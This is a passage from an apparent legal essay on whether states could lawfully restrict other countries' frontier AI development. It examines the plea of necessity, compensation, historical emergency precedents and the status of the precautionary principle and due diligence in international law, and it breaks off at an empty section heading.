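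Article 25 does not require a state to have a mandate to plead a community interest. The Commission also chose the phrase "international community as a whole" over "international community of States as a whole". Denying states could argue that the community therefore includes people as well as governments, and that people would die in a catastrophe however their governments had voted. They could also cite Article 48, under which any state may act alone when another breaches an obligation owed to the community. But Article 48 allows a state to complain of a breach, and denying states would be committing one. Even under Article 48, the Commission thought a state claiming reparation for others might have to prove it was acting in their interest.

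If most governments objected, they could point to two resolutions on AI that the General Assembly adopted by consensus in 2024, one proposed by the United States and the other by China. Both called for helping developing countries benefit from AI. Neither is binding or deals with systems that escape human control, but they are probably the best record of what governments have jointly said they want.

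Human survival would remain an important interest even if a majority of states voted against the restriction. Their opposition would matter more to whether denying countries the technology was a reasonable way to protect that interest. Article 25 also lists the international community's interests among those a restriction could harm, so the objecting states could argue that dividing the world into countries that may develop AI and countries that may not would itself damage the community. Without very strong scientific evidence, a court would struggle to accept that a handful of governments understood humanity's interests better than all the others.

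### What a denied state could claim as essential

A state that pleads necessity has to prove that it meets the conditions, so uncertainty about what AI is worth to the denied state should count against the denying states. The denied state would still need to explain what it stood to lose. Manton thinks courts should usually defer to a state about which interests are essential to it, because states differ and judges are badly placed to correct them. But in *Von Pezold* the tribunal found that the only essential interest at stake was the political survival of the government and its president, which did not count as an interest of the state. A government that wanted AI mainly to watch its opponents would have the same difficulty.

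Security is the denied state's strongest claim. Lawyers have always treated a state's existence as an essential interest, and a country without frontier AI systems might be unable to protect its army or computer networks from countries that had them. The claim is weaker if the denying states also stop frontier AI development, because the denied state would then fall no further behind them. If the denying states carried on, their restriction would help create the military gap that the denied state feared.

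A state also has a strong claim based on health where its people already depend on a service. Ago's list of essential interests included the continued functioning of essential services, and in 2010 a tribunal accepted that water and sewerage for nearly ten million people in Buenos Aires qualified. A hospital system that already ran on foreign AI would be comparable. Under the two main UN human rights covenants, a people may never be "deprived of its own means of subsistence", which could matter if denying states switched off systems that distributed food. Cures that a future model might discover are a weaker basis for a claim, because they are about as speculative as the catastrophe.

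Economic development is harder to rely on. Three of the Argentine tribunals thought that even Argentina's collapse was not severe enough for a plea of necessity. *LG&E* applied a less strict standard, but a country that merely grew more slowly than it could have would probably not meet that standard either. The General Assembly declared a right to development in 1986, by 146 votes to one, with eight abstentions and the United States voting against. However, the declaration is not a treaty, and it gives no country a right to a particular technology.

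Article 15 of the International Covenant on Economic, Social and Cultural Rights sounds more promising. It recognises everyone's right "to enjoy the benefits of scientific progress and its applications", and more than 170 states have joined the Covenant. As a legal basis for frontier AI development, however, it has several weaknesses:

- The right belongs to people, who hold it mainly against their own governments. Duties towards people in other countries are vaguer and mostly concern cooperation.
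- Governments have promised to achieve the Covenant's rights progressively, as their resources allow.
- Article 4 permits legal limits that are compatible with the rights and promote the general welfare. Preventing a catastrophe would surely do that.
- The United States signed the Covenant in 1977 but has never ratified it.

People can also enjoy the benefits of AI without their country training a frontier system. Article 15 is therefore much more useful against a ban on medical software or scientific exchange than against a ban on very large training runs. It may still affect how denying states impose a restriction. The UN committee that monitors the Covenant said in 1997 that sanctions should "always take full account" of the Covenant, and the International Law Commission cited this in its discussion of countermeasures, which are taken against states that have broken the law. People in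 a state that has done nothing wrong should have at least as much protection.

The denied state's most ambitious argument would be that the restriction violates self-determination, the right of peoples to decide their political status and pursue their own development. The Commission lists self-determination among the peremptory norms, so if a restriction breached it, Article 26 would prevent the states imposing the restriction from pleading necessity. But no court has held that self-determination includes a right to obtain advanced technology from abroad, and such a right would make every embargo legally suspect.

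### Extinction and dependence

The denying states' best reply is that extinction would destroy all of these interests, including military and economic ones, so a restriction that prevented it would protect the denied state along with everyone else. This argument would be very hard to answer if a court accepted that the danger was grave and imminent and that the restriction would substantially reduce it.

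The denied state could say that it is entitled to judge its own interests, and that it would have consented if the benefit were so obvious. This objection has some force, because states are legally equal and none is another's guardian. But the state's refusal may be a poor guide to the world's interests. A country of 50 million people would suffer about 0.6 per cent of the deaths in a human extinction but might keep most of the profits from a successful AI programme, so it has a reason to accept risks that the rest of the world would refuse. The denying states have the same incentive. The United States has about 4 per cent of the world's population, so its government is deciding mostly about other people's lives when it lets its laboratories continue.

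The denied state's better argument is that it would become dependent on others. A country that may use AI but not develop it has to rely on foreign suppliers, who can raise the price, attach political conditions or end the service during a dispute. Russia's cuts to Europe's gas supplies in 2022 showed how expensive this can be. If AI came to run much of the economy and the armed forces, permanent dependence on a rival could be among the worst things that could happen to a state short of conquest.

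The law only partly supports the claim that economic dependence can impair a state's essential interests. In 1931 the Permanent Court of International Justice, the predecessor of the International Court of Justice, advised by eight votes to seven that a planned customs union with Germany would breach Austria's promise to preserve its economic independence. Judges can therefore treat economic dependence as a serious matter. But Austria had made a specific promise, and Judge Dionisio Anzilotti, who agreed with the result, wrote that a state's legal independence has nothing to do with how much it depends on other countries in practice. Most countries already import their airliners and advanced chips, and few people think that this alone impairs their essential interests.

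How badly denial impaired those interests would therefore depend on its terms. A short restriction on the largest training runs, with guaranteed access to existing models and an independent body to settle supply disputes, would leave a denied state fairly well protected. If the denying states had also stopped their own frontier work, a court that accepted the danger would probably find that the balance favoured them. That would be much less likely if they kept frontier AI to themselves indefinitely and could withdraw access whenever they liked. The denied state would then be most dependent on them and still exposed to a catastrophe that began in one of their laboratories.

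## How long the excuse lasts and who pays

A state that successfully pleads necessity still has the obligation it broke. Under Article 27 of the Articles on State Responsibility, the plea does not remove the state's duty to comply again once the excuse ends, and it leaves open "the question of compensation for any material loss".

### The obligation survives

In the dam case, Hungary invoked necessity to end its 1977 treaty. The International Court of Justice ruled that necessity can leave a treaty dormant but cannot terminate it. Manton finds the same idea in a 1939 case about money that Greece owed a Belgian company. Belgium accepted that a government need not sacrifice essential public services to pay a debt, but argued that the whole debt would remain, "pending the return of more prosperous times".

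An obligation can also revive in part. Article 27 applies "if and to the extent that" the excuse no longer exists. The International Law Commission chose these words to cover conditions that ease gradually, according to its commentary, reprinted in the United Nations materials. Suppose denying states blocked all large training runs because nobody could test the resulting systems for safety. If researchers then developed reliable tests for systems up to a certain size, the denying states would have to allow training up to that size, even if larger systems remained dangerous.

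A state needs a different rule to leave a treaty permanently. The law of treaties lets a state withdraw after a fundamental change of circumstances, but only if the parties did not foresee the change and it radically transforms their remaining obligations. Hungary also made this argument, but the Court rejected it, partly because advances in environmental knowledge were not completely unforeseen. Denying states could plausibly argue that nobody who negotiated the WTO agreements in the early 1990s foresaw frontier AI. They would struggle to show that AI has transformed their obligations, since letting a company export chips involves much the same conduct as it did then.

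### Who bears the loss

Article 27 does not settle who pays. The Commission thought the possible situations were too varied for a general rule, and left the states concerned to agree on an amount. The Commission did explain that a state relying on an excuse might have to pay because it could otherwise shift the cost of defending its own interests onto an innocent state.

The tribunals in the Argentine cases also disagreed about compensation. The *CMS* tribunal rejected Argentina's plea but added that Argentina would have owed compensation even if the plea had succeeded. The committee that reviewed the award criticised the tribunal for reading a duty to pay into a clause that leaves the question open. The *LG&E* tribunal excused Argentina for a limited period and left the losses from that period with the investors. Manton points out that the *LG&E* tribunal mixed up the investment treaty's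 own exception with the customary plea of necessity, so it is unclear which rule produced the result.

Older practice mostly supports compensation. In 1797 arbitrators considered Britain's seizure of the cargo of the *Neptune*, an American ship. One of them, William Pinkney, thought that even if necessity had allowed Britain to force neutral traders to sell to it, Britain could not also force them to accept less than they would have got elsewhere. In 1905 an umpire ruled that Venezuela could, to preserve itself, cancel a French company's concession, but had to compensate the company. Hungary conceded in the dam case that necessity would not free it from compensating its partner.

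Manton concludes that a state that successfully pleads necessity must pay for the material loss it causes. A government that can pass the cost to others will take too many risks, and because states are legally equal, one should not have to finance another's priorities. These are good reasons, but the rule is less settled than Manton suggests. In 1980 Stephen Schwebel, an American member of the Commission, proposed an express duty to compensate, but the Commission did not adopt it. Roberto Ago thought some cases called for full compensation and others for none.

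If denying states did have to pay, the amount would be hard to calculate. Suppose a denied state had spent 10 billion dollars on a data centre that could not open without chips, and could recover 6 billion by selling the land and equipment. The remaining 4 billion is a fairly clear material loss. The profits the data centre might have earned are much more speculative. The *Sempra* tribunal noted that investors could not have "merrily sailed through" Argentina's crisis even if Argentina had kept its promises. Denying states could similarly argue that a programme with a serious chance of ending in catastrophe was worth much less than its owners had hoped. A court that had accepted their plea of necessity could hardly ignore that argument.

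The denied state would have a good argument for compensation if the denying states' own companies had profited from the restriction. Manton cites research suggesting that investment tribunals may consider whether a state's conduct transferred wealth to that state. If American companies sold AI services to a country that could no longer build its own, it would be hard to justify making that country bear the loss too.

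### Justification or excuse

Lawyers distinguish justified acts from excused ones. A justified act is the right thing to do in the circumstances, so it wrongs nobody. An excused act is still wrong, but the law spares the actor some or all of the usual consequences.

Two American cases about docks show why the difference matters. In *Ploof v. Putnam* (1908), a family caught in a storm on Lake Champlain tied their boat to a private dock. The dock owner's servant cast it off, and the storm wrecked it. Vermont's highest court held that the family had been entitled to moor there and that the owner could be liable for turning them away. In *Vincent v. Lake Erie Transportation* (1910), a ship's crew sensibly kept it tied to a dock during a storm, and the Minnesota court made the shipowner pay 500 dollars for the damage to the dock. Under these decisions, a dock owner may not turn away a boat that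 needs shelter from a storm, but can claim compensation afterwards for damage to the dock.

International lawyers disagree about whether necessity is a justification or an excuse. The phrase "circumstances precluding wrongfulness" suggests justification, and Ago wrote in 1979 that when one of these circumstances is present, no obligation is breached. James Crawford later recognised that the list of these circumstances mixed justifications with excuses but decided not to separate them. Sloane thinks Article 25 turned a traditional excuse into a justification. Manton thinks necessity is still an excuse and would call it a circumstance precluding responsibility instead.

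Both writers treat a duty to compensate as a sign that necessity is an excuse, because a state that has done nothing wrong should have nothing to repair. That sign is not conclusive, because the Minnesota shipowner had acted properly and still had to pay, and the Commission noted that states may owe compensation for lawful acts, such as taking property for a public purpose. A denied state could therefore claim compensation whether necessity excuses a wrongful act or makes the act lawful.

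Whether necessity justifies the restriction or only excuses it matters more for how a denied state may resist. The state may always look for other suppliers, because it has no duty to cooperate with its own restriction. Countermeasures, such as suspending the patents of the denying states' companies, are lawful only against a state that is responsible for a wrongful act. If necessity justifies the restriction, there is no wrongful act. If necessity only excuses it, the act is still wrongful, but the denying states are not responsible for it in the usual way, so countermeasures would probably be unlawful too. The denied state could use countermeasures if the denying states kept the restriction after the danger had passed or refused to pay compensation they owed.

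The classification could also affect countries that help. Under Article 16, a state may be responsible for knowingly assisting another state's wrongful act. A justified restriction is not wrongful, but if the restricting state only has an excuse, the act is still wrongful and a country that helps may need an excuse of its own. This could matter a great deal for chips, because an effective restriction depends on several governments, and some may have contributed much less to the danger than others.

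### Whether there should be a general plea at all

Sloane's criticism goes beyond the doubts about custom and classification. Many national legal systems let a person break the law to prevent a greater harm. Sloane argues that this works because those systems have a rough ranking of values, and because a court can review the person's choice and the police can enforce the court's decision. International law has no institutions with comparable authority. Officials also owe their first loyalty to their own people, so they can be expected to put their own country's interests first. In practice, the decision is theirs unless a court later reviews it.

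Sloane accepts necessity clauses in particular fields, such as trade law, where the clause has a clear purpose and an effective institution supervises it. But Sloane worries that Article 25 gives a state "two bites at the apple". A state that failed to meet a treaty's own emergency exception could try again under the general rule, as denying states would do if they lost under GATT's security exception.

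Manton replies that people can abuse any defence, including self-defence, yet nobody proposes to abolish it. Tribunals have rejected most pleas of necessity, and without the plea governments in a real emergency would break the law anyway. This is a fair answer for Argentina, which had agreed in advance to arbitration with investors, but it is less reassuring for AI, because the governments best placed to deny AI to others might never have to defend their plea before a judge. The United States withdrew its general acceptance of the International Court of Justice's jurisdiction in 1985, China does not accept it, and a member that loses a WTO case can stall the ruling by appealing to a body that no longer functions.

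Sloane would keep a form of necessity but have decision-makers weigh the competing interests openly, guided by human dignity and welfare rather than the survival of states as such. States that deny others a technology might welcome this, since their best argument concerns billions of lives. But this approach would also count against them if they had ignored the restriction's effects on patients and workers in the denied state, or if they mainly wanted to preserve their own lead.

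### Seals, oil and fish

Three episodes in the Commission's commentary suggest how emergency action can lead to agreed rules, although none produced a court ruling on necessity.

In 1892 a Russian cruiser seized three British sealing ships outside Russian waters, more than 40 miles from the Commander Islands. The next year Russia banned sealing within 10 nautical miles of its coast and within 30 nautical miles of the islands. Its foreign minister spoke of "absolute necessity" but also compared the seizures to force majeure and self-defence, so it is unclear which excuse he meant. He offered to negotiate a longer-term settlement, and Britain accepted the zones, but not retroactively. In 1911 Britain, Japan, Russia and the United States banned sealing at sea across the North Pacific. Canada and Japan, whose hunters lost the most, received a share of the skins that Russia and the United States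 took on land.

Britain bombed the *Torrey Canyon* in March 1967 only after other attempts to deal with the oil had failed. In November 1969 governments adopted a convention that lets a coastal state act against a foreign ship on the high seas when an accident creates a "grave and imminent danger" of oil pollution. The coastal state must normally consult the ship's home country first, except in extreme urgency. Its measures must be proportionate, and it must pay for damage beyond what was reasonably necessary. The convention thus settled in advance, for oil pollution accidents, several questions that Article 27 leaves open.

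Canada seized the *Estai* in March 1995, about 245 miles from its coast. In April it agreed with the European Community to stop applying its fishing rules to Spanish and Portuguese ships, while both sides reserved their legal positions. In August a UN conference adopted an agreement on fish stocks that cross national boundaries, which allows members of regional fisheries organisations to inspect each other's ships on the high seas. The seizure added urgency to the conference, which had begun in 1993. Canada was not eager for a ruling, since in 1994 it had excluded such disputes from its acceptance of the Court's jurisdiction on the same day that it authorised the seizures.

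No state protested against the bombing of the *Torrey Canyon*, not even Liberia, where the ship was registered. This silence proves little, because Britain made no legal claim that others could accept or reject, and Liberia may have seen no point in complaining about a ruined ship. Sloane thinks the speed with which states concluded the convention is better evidence, and that it shows they did not want to leave such decisions to whichever government was affected. Spain and the European Community both protested in the *Estai* case, and denying states should expect protests too.

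The episodes are therefore better evidence of how governments behave than of what the law allows. They are also easier cases than AI, because each government acted at sea, against particular ships or within a limited area, and did not try to hold back another country's technology. The agreed rules bound only states that accepted them, so a treaty on frontier AI development would not by itself bind a state that was denied the technology and refused to join.

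### A halt that lasts decades

In these episodes the emergency measure at most filled a gap until governments could agree on something better. Necessity could likewise excuse a restriction on AI while governments negotiated rules for everyone. The idea that the plea should be brief goes at least as far back as 1842, when the British envoy Lord Ashburton, discussing a British attack on the American steamer *Caroline*, accepted that necessity could override respect for another country's territory only "for the shortest possible period". In 2007 the *Sempra* tribunal thought that Argentina's repeated extensions of its 2002 Emergency Law were hard to reconcile with the temporary nature of the plea. A thirty-year halt would be much harder to reconcile with it.

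Denying states could reply that Article 27 sets no time limit. If it takes thirty years to learn how to control highly capable AI, the peril lasts that long, and so should the excuse. A danger that is small in any one year can also be large over a generation. If frontier AI development carried a 2 per cent chance of catastrophe each year, the chance of at least one catastrophe in thirty years would be about 45 per cent.

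The reply is correct about Article 27, but denying states would have to satisfy Article 25 for the whole period, and most of its conditions become harder to meet as time passes. In any year they could point to only a 2 per cent chance of catastrophe in the next twelve months, which is a weak basis for calling the peril imminent. They would have had decades to negotiate, so they would struggle to argue that breaking their obligations was still the only way to avert the peril. The harm to the denied state would probably grow, since a country can recover from a two-year delay more easily than from missing a generation of technology. And if the denying states had obstructed a treaty, they would have helped to prolong the emergency they relied on.

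A very long suspension would also come close to ending the obligation, and the Court held that necessity cannot end an obligation. The states imposing a restriction would have a much better case if it expired after two years unless a new scientific review supported renewing it, particularly if they had meanwhile offered the denied state a treaty that also limited their own laboratories.

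## What the precautionary principle says and whether it binds all states

Hungary lost its plea of necessity in the dam case because it could not show that the danger was certain enough. It had also relied on precaution. According to Fitzmaurice, in *The Gabčíkovo-Nagymaros Case and Water Law*, Hungary argued that the precautionary principle had turned the old duty not to damage another country's territory into a duty of prevention owed to all states. The Court did not apply the principle. Nagy (2022), in *Buds to Blossom Later*, suggests that the Court could have decided differently if states had by then accepted precaution and two related ideas, environmental impact assessment and fairness to future generations. Nagy was one of Hungary's lawyers and admits to being partial. Denying states would want to make a similar argument, and would have to show that precaution has become law since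 1997 and that it covers AI.

### The wording of Principle 15

Many later treaties copy or adapt Principle 15 of the United Nations' *Rio Declaration on Environment and Development*, which governments adopted in 1992. Under Principle 15, states are to apply the precautionary approach widely, "according to their capabilities", to protect the environment. If there is a threat of serious or irreversible damage, gaps in scientific knowledge "shall not be used as a reason for postponing cost-effective measures" against environmental degradation.

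The damage must be serious or irreversible, but need not be both. An oil spill can be serious even if the coast recovers within ten years, and the extinction of an obscure beetle species is irreversible even if few people notice. The seabed chamber of the International Tribunal for the Law of the Sea (ITLOS) pointed out in *Responsibilities and Obligations of States with Respect to Activities in the Area* (2011) that these conditions narrow the very general call for precaution with which Principle 15 begins. Human extinction would easily be serious and irreversible enough, but Principle 15 is difficult to apply to AI because it concerns the environment.

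Principle 15 bars a government from putting off a measure merely because the science is unsettled. The government may still refuse because the measure is unlikely to work, or because it has more urgent uses for the money. Principle 15 also leaves open how much evidence makes something a "threat". Some evidence must be required, since otherwise anyone could trigger the principle by imagining a disaster. The seabed chamber later looked for "plausible indications of potential risks", a far lower standard than the clearly established peril a state must show to plead necessity.

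The response has to be "cost-effective". Druzin, Boute and Ramsden (2025), in *Confronting Catastrophic Risk*, warn against confusing this with cost-benefit analysis. If two filters would each remove 90 per cent of the mercury from a factory's smoke, one for 2 million dollars and the other for 5 million, the cheaper filter is the cost-effective one, even if the mercury does less than 2 million dollars' worth of damage. A cost-benefit analysis would also compare the filter's price with the value of removing the mercury.

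Principle 15 is addressed to states, and richer and more expert states have to do more, but the Rio Declaration is not legally binding. The UN climate treaty, which governments finished negotiating a month earlier, does bind its members, but it contains nearly the same sentence with the weaker "should not" in place of "shall not".

Some governments, notably the United States, prefer to call precaution an "approach", because "principle" sounds more like law. The seabed chamber noted that a standard mining contract used "approach" in English and "principle" in French. The International Court of Justice now writes "approach or principle", so the label probably matters less than it used to.

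### Stronger versions

Ten years before Rio, the UN General Assembly adopted the World Charter for Nature by 111 votes to one, with the United States against. Under the Charter, people proposing activities that are likely to pose a significant risk to nature have to show that the benefits outweigh the potential damage, and "where potential adverse effects are not fully understood, the activities should not proceed".

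The Charter's rule is much stricter than Principle 15. Principle 15 stops a regulator from using uncertainty as a reason to delay protective measures, whereas the Charter treats uncertainty as a reason to halt the activity. Few new technologies would pass the Charter's test, because people rarely understand all the effects of a technology before they use it. Frontier AI development would fail if the test applied to it. But the Charter is not binding either, and its key sentence uses the word "should".

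Governments have sometimes accepted a strict version of the principle as binding for a particular activity. A 1992 treaty on the north-east Atlantic required states that wanted to keep the option of dumping certain radioactive wastes at sea to report scientific studies showing that dumping would not endanger people or marine life. This put the burden of proof on the states that wanted to take the risk, but only for those wastes in that region.

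Some lawyers read the general principle as a duty to act. Arie Trouwborst, a Dutch specialist in environmental law, wrote in 2007 that states must take "effective and proportional action" where there are reasonable grounds for concern about serious or irreversible environmental harm. Principle 15 does not impose that duty, since a state can obey it and still do nothing for reasons other than scientific uncertainty.

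The American law professor Cass Sunstein, the best-known critic of the strong versions, objects that they are paralysing because regulating also carries risks. A strict precautionary rule would forbid AI research that might end in catastrophe, but it would also forbid a halt that might deprive the world of a cure for cancer. Yet Druzin and colleagues point out that Sunstein accepts precaution for potential catastrophes whose probability nobody can estimate. The worst fears about AI fit that description fairly well. Druzin and colleagues also quote Vanuatu's ambassador, who told climate negotiators in 1991 that small island states could not wait for conclusive proof because "the proof, we fear, will kill us."

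These arguments concern which version of precaution makes sensible policy. A policy may be sensible without being law, so denying states would also need to show where the obligation comes from.

### How a principle becomes binding

A principle becomes customary law if states follow it consistently and believe that the law requires it, and it can then bind a state that has never agreed to it. Treaties may record a custom or help one develop, but a long list of them is not enough, since a state may be following a treaty only because it joined. In 1969 the International Court of Justice refused to treat one treaty's rule for dividing the seabed as custom, partly because many of the states that had used the rule were members of that treaty or about to become members.

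Precaution appears in treaties on climate, fisheries, biodiversity, marine pollution and chemicals, but it is less clear that this practice supports a single rule. *Principles of International Environmental Law* (2018), a leading textbook by Philippe Sands, Jacqueline Peel and two co-authors, finds "no clear and uniform understanding" among states of what precaution means. It nevertheless finds a strong argument that precaution is a principle of customary law. Owen McIntyre and Thomas Mosedale thought in 1997 that it had already become one.

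Even a custom may not bind every state. Under the usual view, a state that objected persistently while the custom was forming is exempt.

Lawyers also use "principle" in two other senses. General principles of law are a separate source of obligations, which courts have traditionally found in rules common to national legal systems. A guiding principle is weaker. It helps a court interpret a treaty or a customary rule, but a state does not break international law merely by departing from it. Much of the disagreement about precaution is over which of these it is.

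### The rulings from 1998 to 2024

The WTO's Appellate Body faced the question first, in *EC Measures Concerning Meat and Meat Products (Hormones)* (1998). The United States and Canada had complained about the European Community's ban on meat from cattle treated with growth hormones. The European Community argued that precaution was already a general rule of customary law, and the United States replied that it was only an approach. The Appellate Body declined to choose between these positions. Druzin and colleagues quote its view that the principle, "at least outside the field of international environmental law, still awaits authoritative formulation".

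That May, a British trade minister told the House of Lords that the ruling had "confirmed" the application of the precautionary principle, according to Hansard (1998). This was true only in a limited sense. The Appellate Body saw precaution reflected in a clause of the WTO's agreement on food safety that permits provisional measures when scientific evidence is insufficient, but it did not find that precaution bound states independently of the treaty.

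If the United States ever restricted AI in other countries in the name of precaution, a state denied the technology could object by quoting the argument the United States made in this case.

In 2006 a WTO panel considering complaints about European delays in approving genetically modified crops observed that the precautionary principle's legal status was still debated. No international court, it said, had yet authoritatively recognised the principle as general or customary international law. The panel saw no need to settle the question itself.

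The International Court of Justice could have declared precaution binding on all states in the 2010 *Pulp Mills* case, but it did not. Uruguay had allowed a large pulp mill on the river it shares with Argentina, and Argentina argued that precaution required Uruguay to prove that the mill would not cause significant damage. The Court accepted only that precaution "may be relevant" in interpreting the two countries' treaty on the river, and held that it did not reverse the burden of proof. Yet in the same judgment the Court was willing to announce a new general duty where it thought that states had accepted one. It said that an environmental impact assessment "may now be considered a requirement under general international law" for industrial projects that could seriously harm a neighbouring state.

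The seabed chamber went further in 2011, in an advisory opinion on states that sponsor mining companies in the deep seabed outside national waters. The mining regulations required sponsoring states to apply Principle 15, which made the principle binding for those activities. The chamber added that precaution is "an integral part" of the care that sponsoring states owe even where the regulations do not apply. It also thought that the growing number of treaties that include precaution had "initiated a trend" towards making it part of customary international law.

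The chamber found only a trend towards custom, and part of its evidence was thin. It relied on the sentence in *Pulp Mills* that precaution "may be relevant" to one river treaty. According to a later commentary from the American Society of International Law (ASIL), the chamber's opinion "of course further supports" the trend. But repetition by courts shows little about what states believe they must do, and Sloane made a similar complaint about the customary status of necessity. The chamber had better evidence in the treaties themselves.

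In May 2024 the full tribunal gave its opinion on climate change, at the request of a group of small island states. ITLOS (2024) held that scientific certainty is not required and that states "must apply the precautionary approach" in regulating marine pollution from greenhouse gases. This is the firmest language in any of these rulings. But the tribunal was interpreting the UN Convention on the Law of the Sea, and found precaution implicit in the treaty's definition of pollution, which covers substances that are likely to cause harm as well as those that already have. On customary law, it only quoted the chamber's sentence about a trend, written thirteen years earlier, and did not say that the trend was complete.

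### The International Court's climate opinion

In July 2025 the International Court of Justice gave its own advisory opinion on climate change. Many of the governments and organisations taking part had addressed precaution, which gave the Court a good opportunity to call it custom. Instead it sorted the ideas before it into groups:

- The duty to prevent significant harm to the environment and the duty to cooperate in protecting it are customary law. The Court wrote that the "customary character" of the duty to cooperate "has been established".
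- Precaution is a guiding principle for interpreting and applying the binding rules, along with sustainable development, equity, fairness to future generations, and the idea that states' responsibilities differ with their history and means.
- The idea that polluters should pay is not part of the applicable law at all, because the climate treaties do not mention it and states have not accepted that it applies between them without a treaty.

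The Court also wrote that, within the climate treaties, the guiding principles "do not constitute standalone obligations". It said that states "are required to" take appropriate measures where there is reliable scientific evidence of a risk of significant harm. It used weaker language where the science is uncertain, saying that states "should" not refrain from or delay preventing harm. The Court agreed with the seabed chamber that precaution is part of due diligence, but concluded only that it "guides States", where it applies, in deciding how much care they owe.

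Some accounts of the opinion are stronger than this. UNRIC's *Climate*, a summary by the UN's information centre for western Europe, reports that the precautionary principle "applies in full", although the Court did not write that.

The Court also did not rule out that precaution is custom, so a lawyer could still try to prove a customary rule from treaties, national laws and official statements. But the Court identified two customary duties in the same part of the opinion and gave precaution a different label. The opinion is not formally binding, though other courts are likely to follow it. As of December 2026, the safer view is that precaution is not an independent customary rule and affects all states mainly through the duty of prevention.

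### The duty of prevention

A state's duty to use due diligence to prevent harm to other states goes back to a dispute over a smelter at Trail, British Columbia, whose fumes damaged farmland in the United States. In 1941 arbitrators ruled that no state may let its territory be used to injure another by fumes when the case is serious and there is "clear and convincing evidence" of the injury. In 1949, after mines in Albanian waters had damaged two British warships, the International Court of Justice held that a state must not knowingly allow its territory to be used for acts contrary to the rights of others. Later rulings extended the environmental duty to areas that belong to no state. In its 2025 opinion the Court also applied the duty to the climate, even though many countries contribute to the damage.

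Due diligence is a duty of conduct, so a state that took all the measures reasonably available to it has not breached the duty merely because harm occurred. The state must pass suitable laws, enforce them against private companies as well as public bodies, and supervise what the companies do. Before allowing an activity that may seriously harm other countries, it must assess the risk, and it may have to notify and consult those countries. The Court added that states must actively look for the scientific information they need, so a government could not avoid the duty by choosing not to investigate.

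The care a state owes depends on the probability and severity of the harm together, so a very severe harm can make up for a low probability, at least to some extent. The International Law Commission took the same approach in its 2001 articles on hazardous activities, which are separate from the Articles on State Responsibility and define "risk" to include a low probability of disastrous harm. No court has read Article 25 of the Articles on State Responsibility in that way. A 10 per cent chance of killing everyone might be too uncertain for a plea of necessity, but it would be more than enough to require care if the duty of prevention applied.

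Fitzmaurice reports a similar point by Leslie-Anne Duvic-Paoli, another scholar of environmental law, who criticises the Court for failing in the dam case to distinguish the high threshold for necessity from the lower one for prevention. The dangers Hungary feared might have been too remote to excuse a breach but serious enough to oblige both governments to prevent them.

Precaution matters most when a state has grounds for suspicion but no proof. Suppose a company wants to collect metal-bearing rocks from the deep seabed, and biologists suspect that the mud its machines stir up will smother animals for miles around. Nobody has measured the effect. If the duty of due diligence arose only once the risk was established, the state sponsoring the company could approve the project and do nothing until someone complained. If due diligence includes precaution, the state has to take the suspicion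 seriously, for example by requiring studies, a small initial test or a limited mining area. Depending on the risk, it may not have to refuse permission.

Courts can reason this way even when they cannot settle the science. In 1999 Australia and New Zealand objected to Japan's experimental fishing for southern bluefin tuna. ITLOS said it could not conclusively assess the scientific evidence, but it called for "prudence and caution" and ordered urgent measures to protect the stock while the dispute continued.

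The duty falls on the state that controls the activity, and states with more resources must meet a higher standard. If the duty covers frontier AI development, it is most demanding for the United States and China. A poorer country with one small laboratory would be held to a lower standard, but it could not ignore the risk.

### Whether precaution reaches beyond the environment

Lawyers disagree about whether the precautionary principle covers anything except the environment, and whether it could cover AI depends on the answer. Trouwborst thinks general international law currently restricts the principle to the environment. Much evidence supports this view. Principle 15 begins with the aim of protecting the environment and ends with preventing environmental degradation. Most of the treaties containing the principle concern nature or pollution. The International Court of Justice and ITLOS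 have discussed precaution mainly in disputes about rivers, fish, the seabed and the climate. In 1998 the Appellate Body was particularly doubtful about the principle's status outside environmental law.

Sands, Peel and their co-authors write that precaution has broad support across many subjects and plays a role outside the environmental field. The WTO's food safety agreement supports their view, as do treaties on toxic chemicals and genetically modified organisms, which protect human health as well as nature. European Union courts have gone furthest. In a 2002 case about the withdrawal of certain medicines, they treated precaution as a general principle of EU law that also protects health and consumer safety.

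This evidence shows that states can extend precaution to new subjects when they want to. It supports less strongly the claim that precaution already covers new subjects without their agreement. The food safety clause binds WTO members because they agreed to it, and EU law binds the Union's members. Nagy also finds that the content of the principle is still debated, especially outside the EU.

Druzin and colleagues make the broadest claim, that precaution is a general principle of international law covering any existential risk to humanity, including AI. They use it to argue that states have a duty to regulate the technology. They rely on the extension of precaution to public health and on the purpose of the early environmental texts. Principle 1 of the Rio Declaration places human beings "at the centre of concerns". Its predecessor, the 1972 Stockholm Declaration, linked both the natural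 and the man-made environment to the right to life, and warned that people's power to transform their surroundings could do "incalculable harm" if used heedlessly. Druzin and colleagues argue that because precaution was always meant to protect people, it would be odd to apply it to a pesticide but not to a technology that might kill everyone.

This argument is persuasive about what the law should be, but it draws conclusions about existing law too quickly. Many of the cited authorities treat precaution as a principle of international environmental law, which does not make it a general principle of all international law. Principle 1 places human beings at the centre of concerns for sustainable development. That explains why states protect the environment, but it does not bring every threat to human life under environmental rules, which would then also govern war and road accidents.

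State practice on AI so far gives little support to those who argue that the precautionary principle binds all states. They themselves complain that existing laws cover privacy, discrimination and product safety but not extinction. The Council of Europe's 2024 convention on AI does require its parties to assess whether some uses of AI need a moratorium or a ban, but it concerns uses that are incompatible with human rights, democracy or the rule of law, and it binds only the states that join. The convention is evidence that governments are willing to consider precaution for AI, but not that they believe they already have a general duty to apply it.

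A narrower argument for applying precaution to AI avoids most of these problems. It relies on the duty of due diligence, which is not limited to environmental harm. The 1949 judgment concerned mines, and the International Law Commission's articles on hazardous activities cover harm to people and property. If a state already has to use due diligence to prevent such harm, its officials could hardly meet that duty while ignoring plausible warnings from their own scientists. Precaution would then apply to AI as part of due diligence, without anyone having to prove that it is a general principle of law.

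This argument has gaps too. The Commission's articles are not a treaty, and they apply only to harm that an activity causes through its physical consequences. They would probably cover an AI system that released a pathogen from a laboratory if the disease spread to neighbouring countries. They would less clearly cover an AI system that crossed borders through the internet and disabled foreign banks or power stations, and states disagree about whether they have a binding duty to prevent cyberattacks from their territory. Even so, due diligence is a better legal basis for precaution about AI than a free-standing principle, because courts have recognised the underlying duty for more than seventy years.

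## Whether precaution permits restricting other states

Precaution can give a government a legal duty to regulate a dangerous activity. It can also serve as a permission, which the government uses to defend a restriction when the science is unsettled. Or it can shift the burden of proof, so that developers must show that a technology is safe before they go ahead. Druzin and colleagues apply all three uses to AI.

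States that want to stop technology development in another country would mostly want the precautionary principle to permit action, since they are already willing to act. Their main difficulty is that the usual legal authorities concern a state regulating its own territory, market or contractors.

### A duty to regulate

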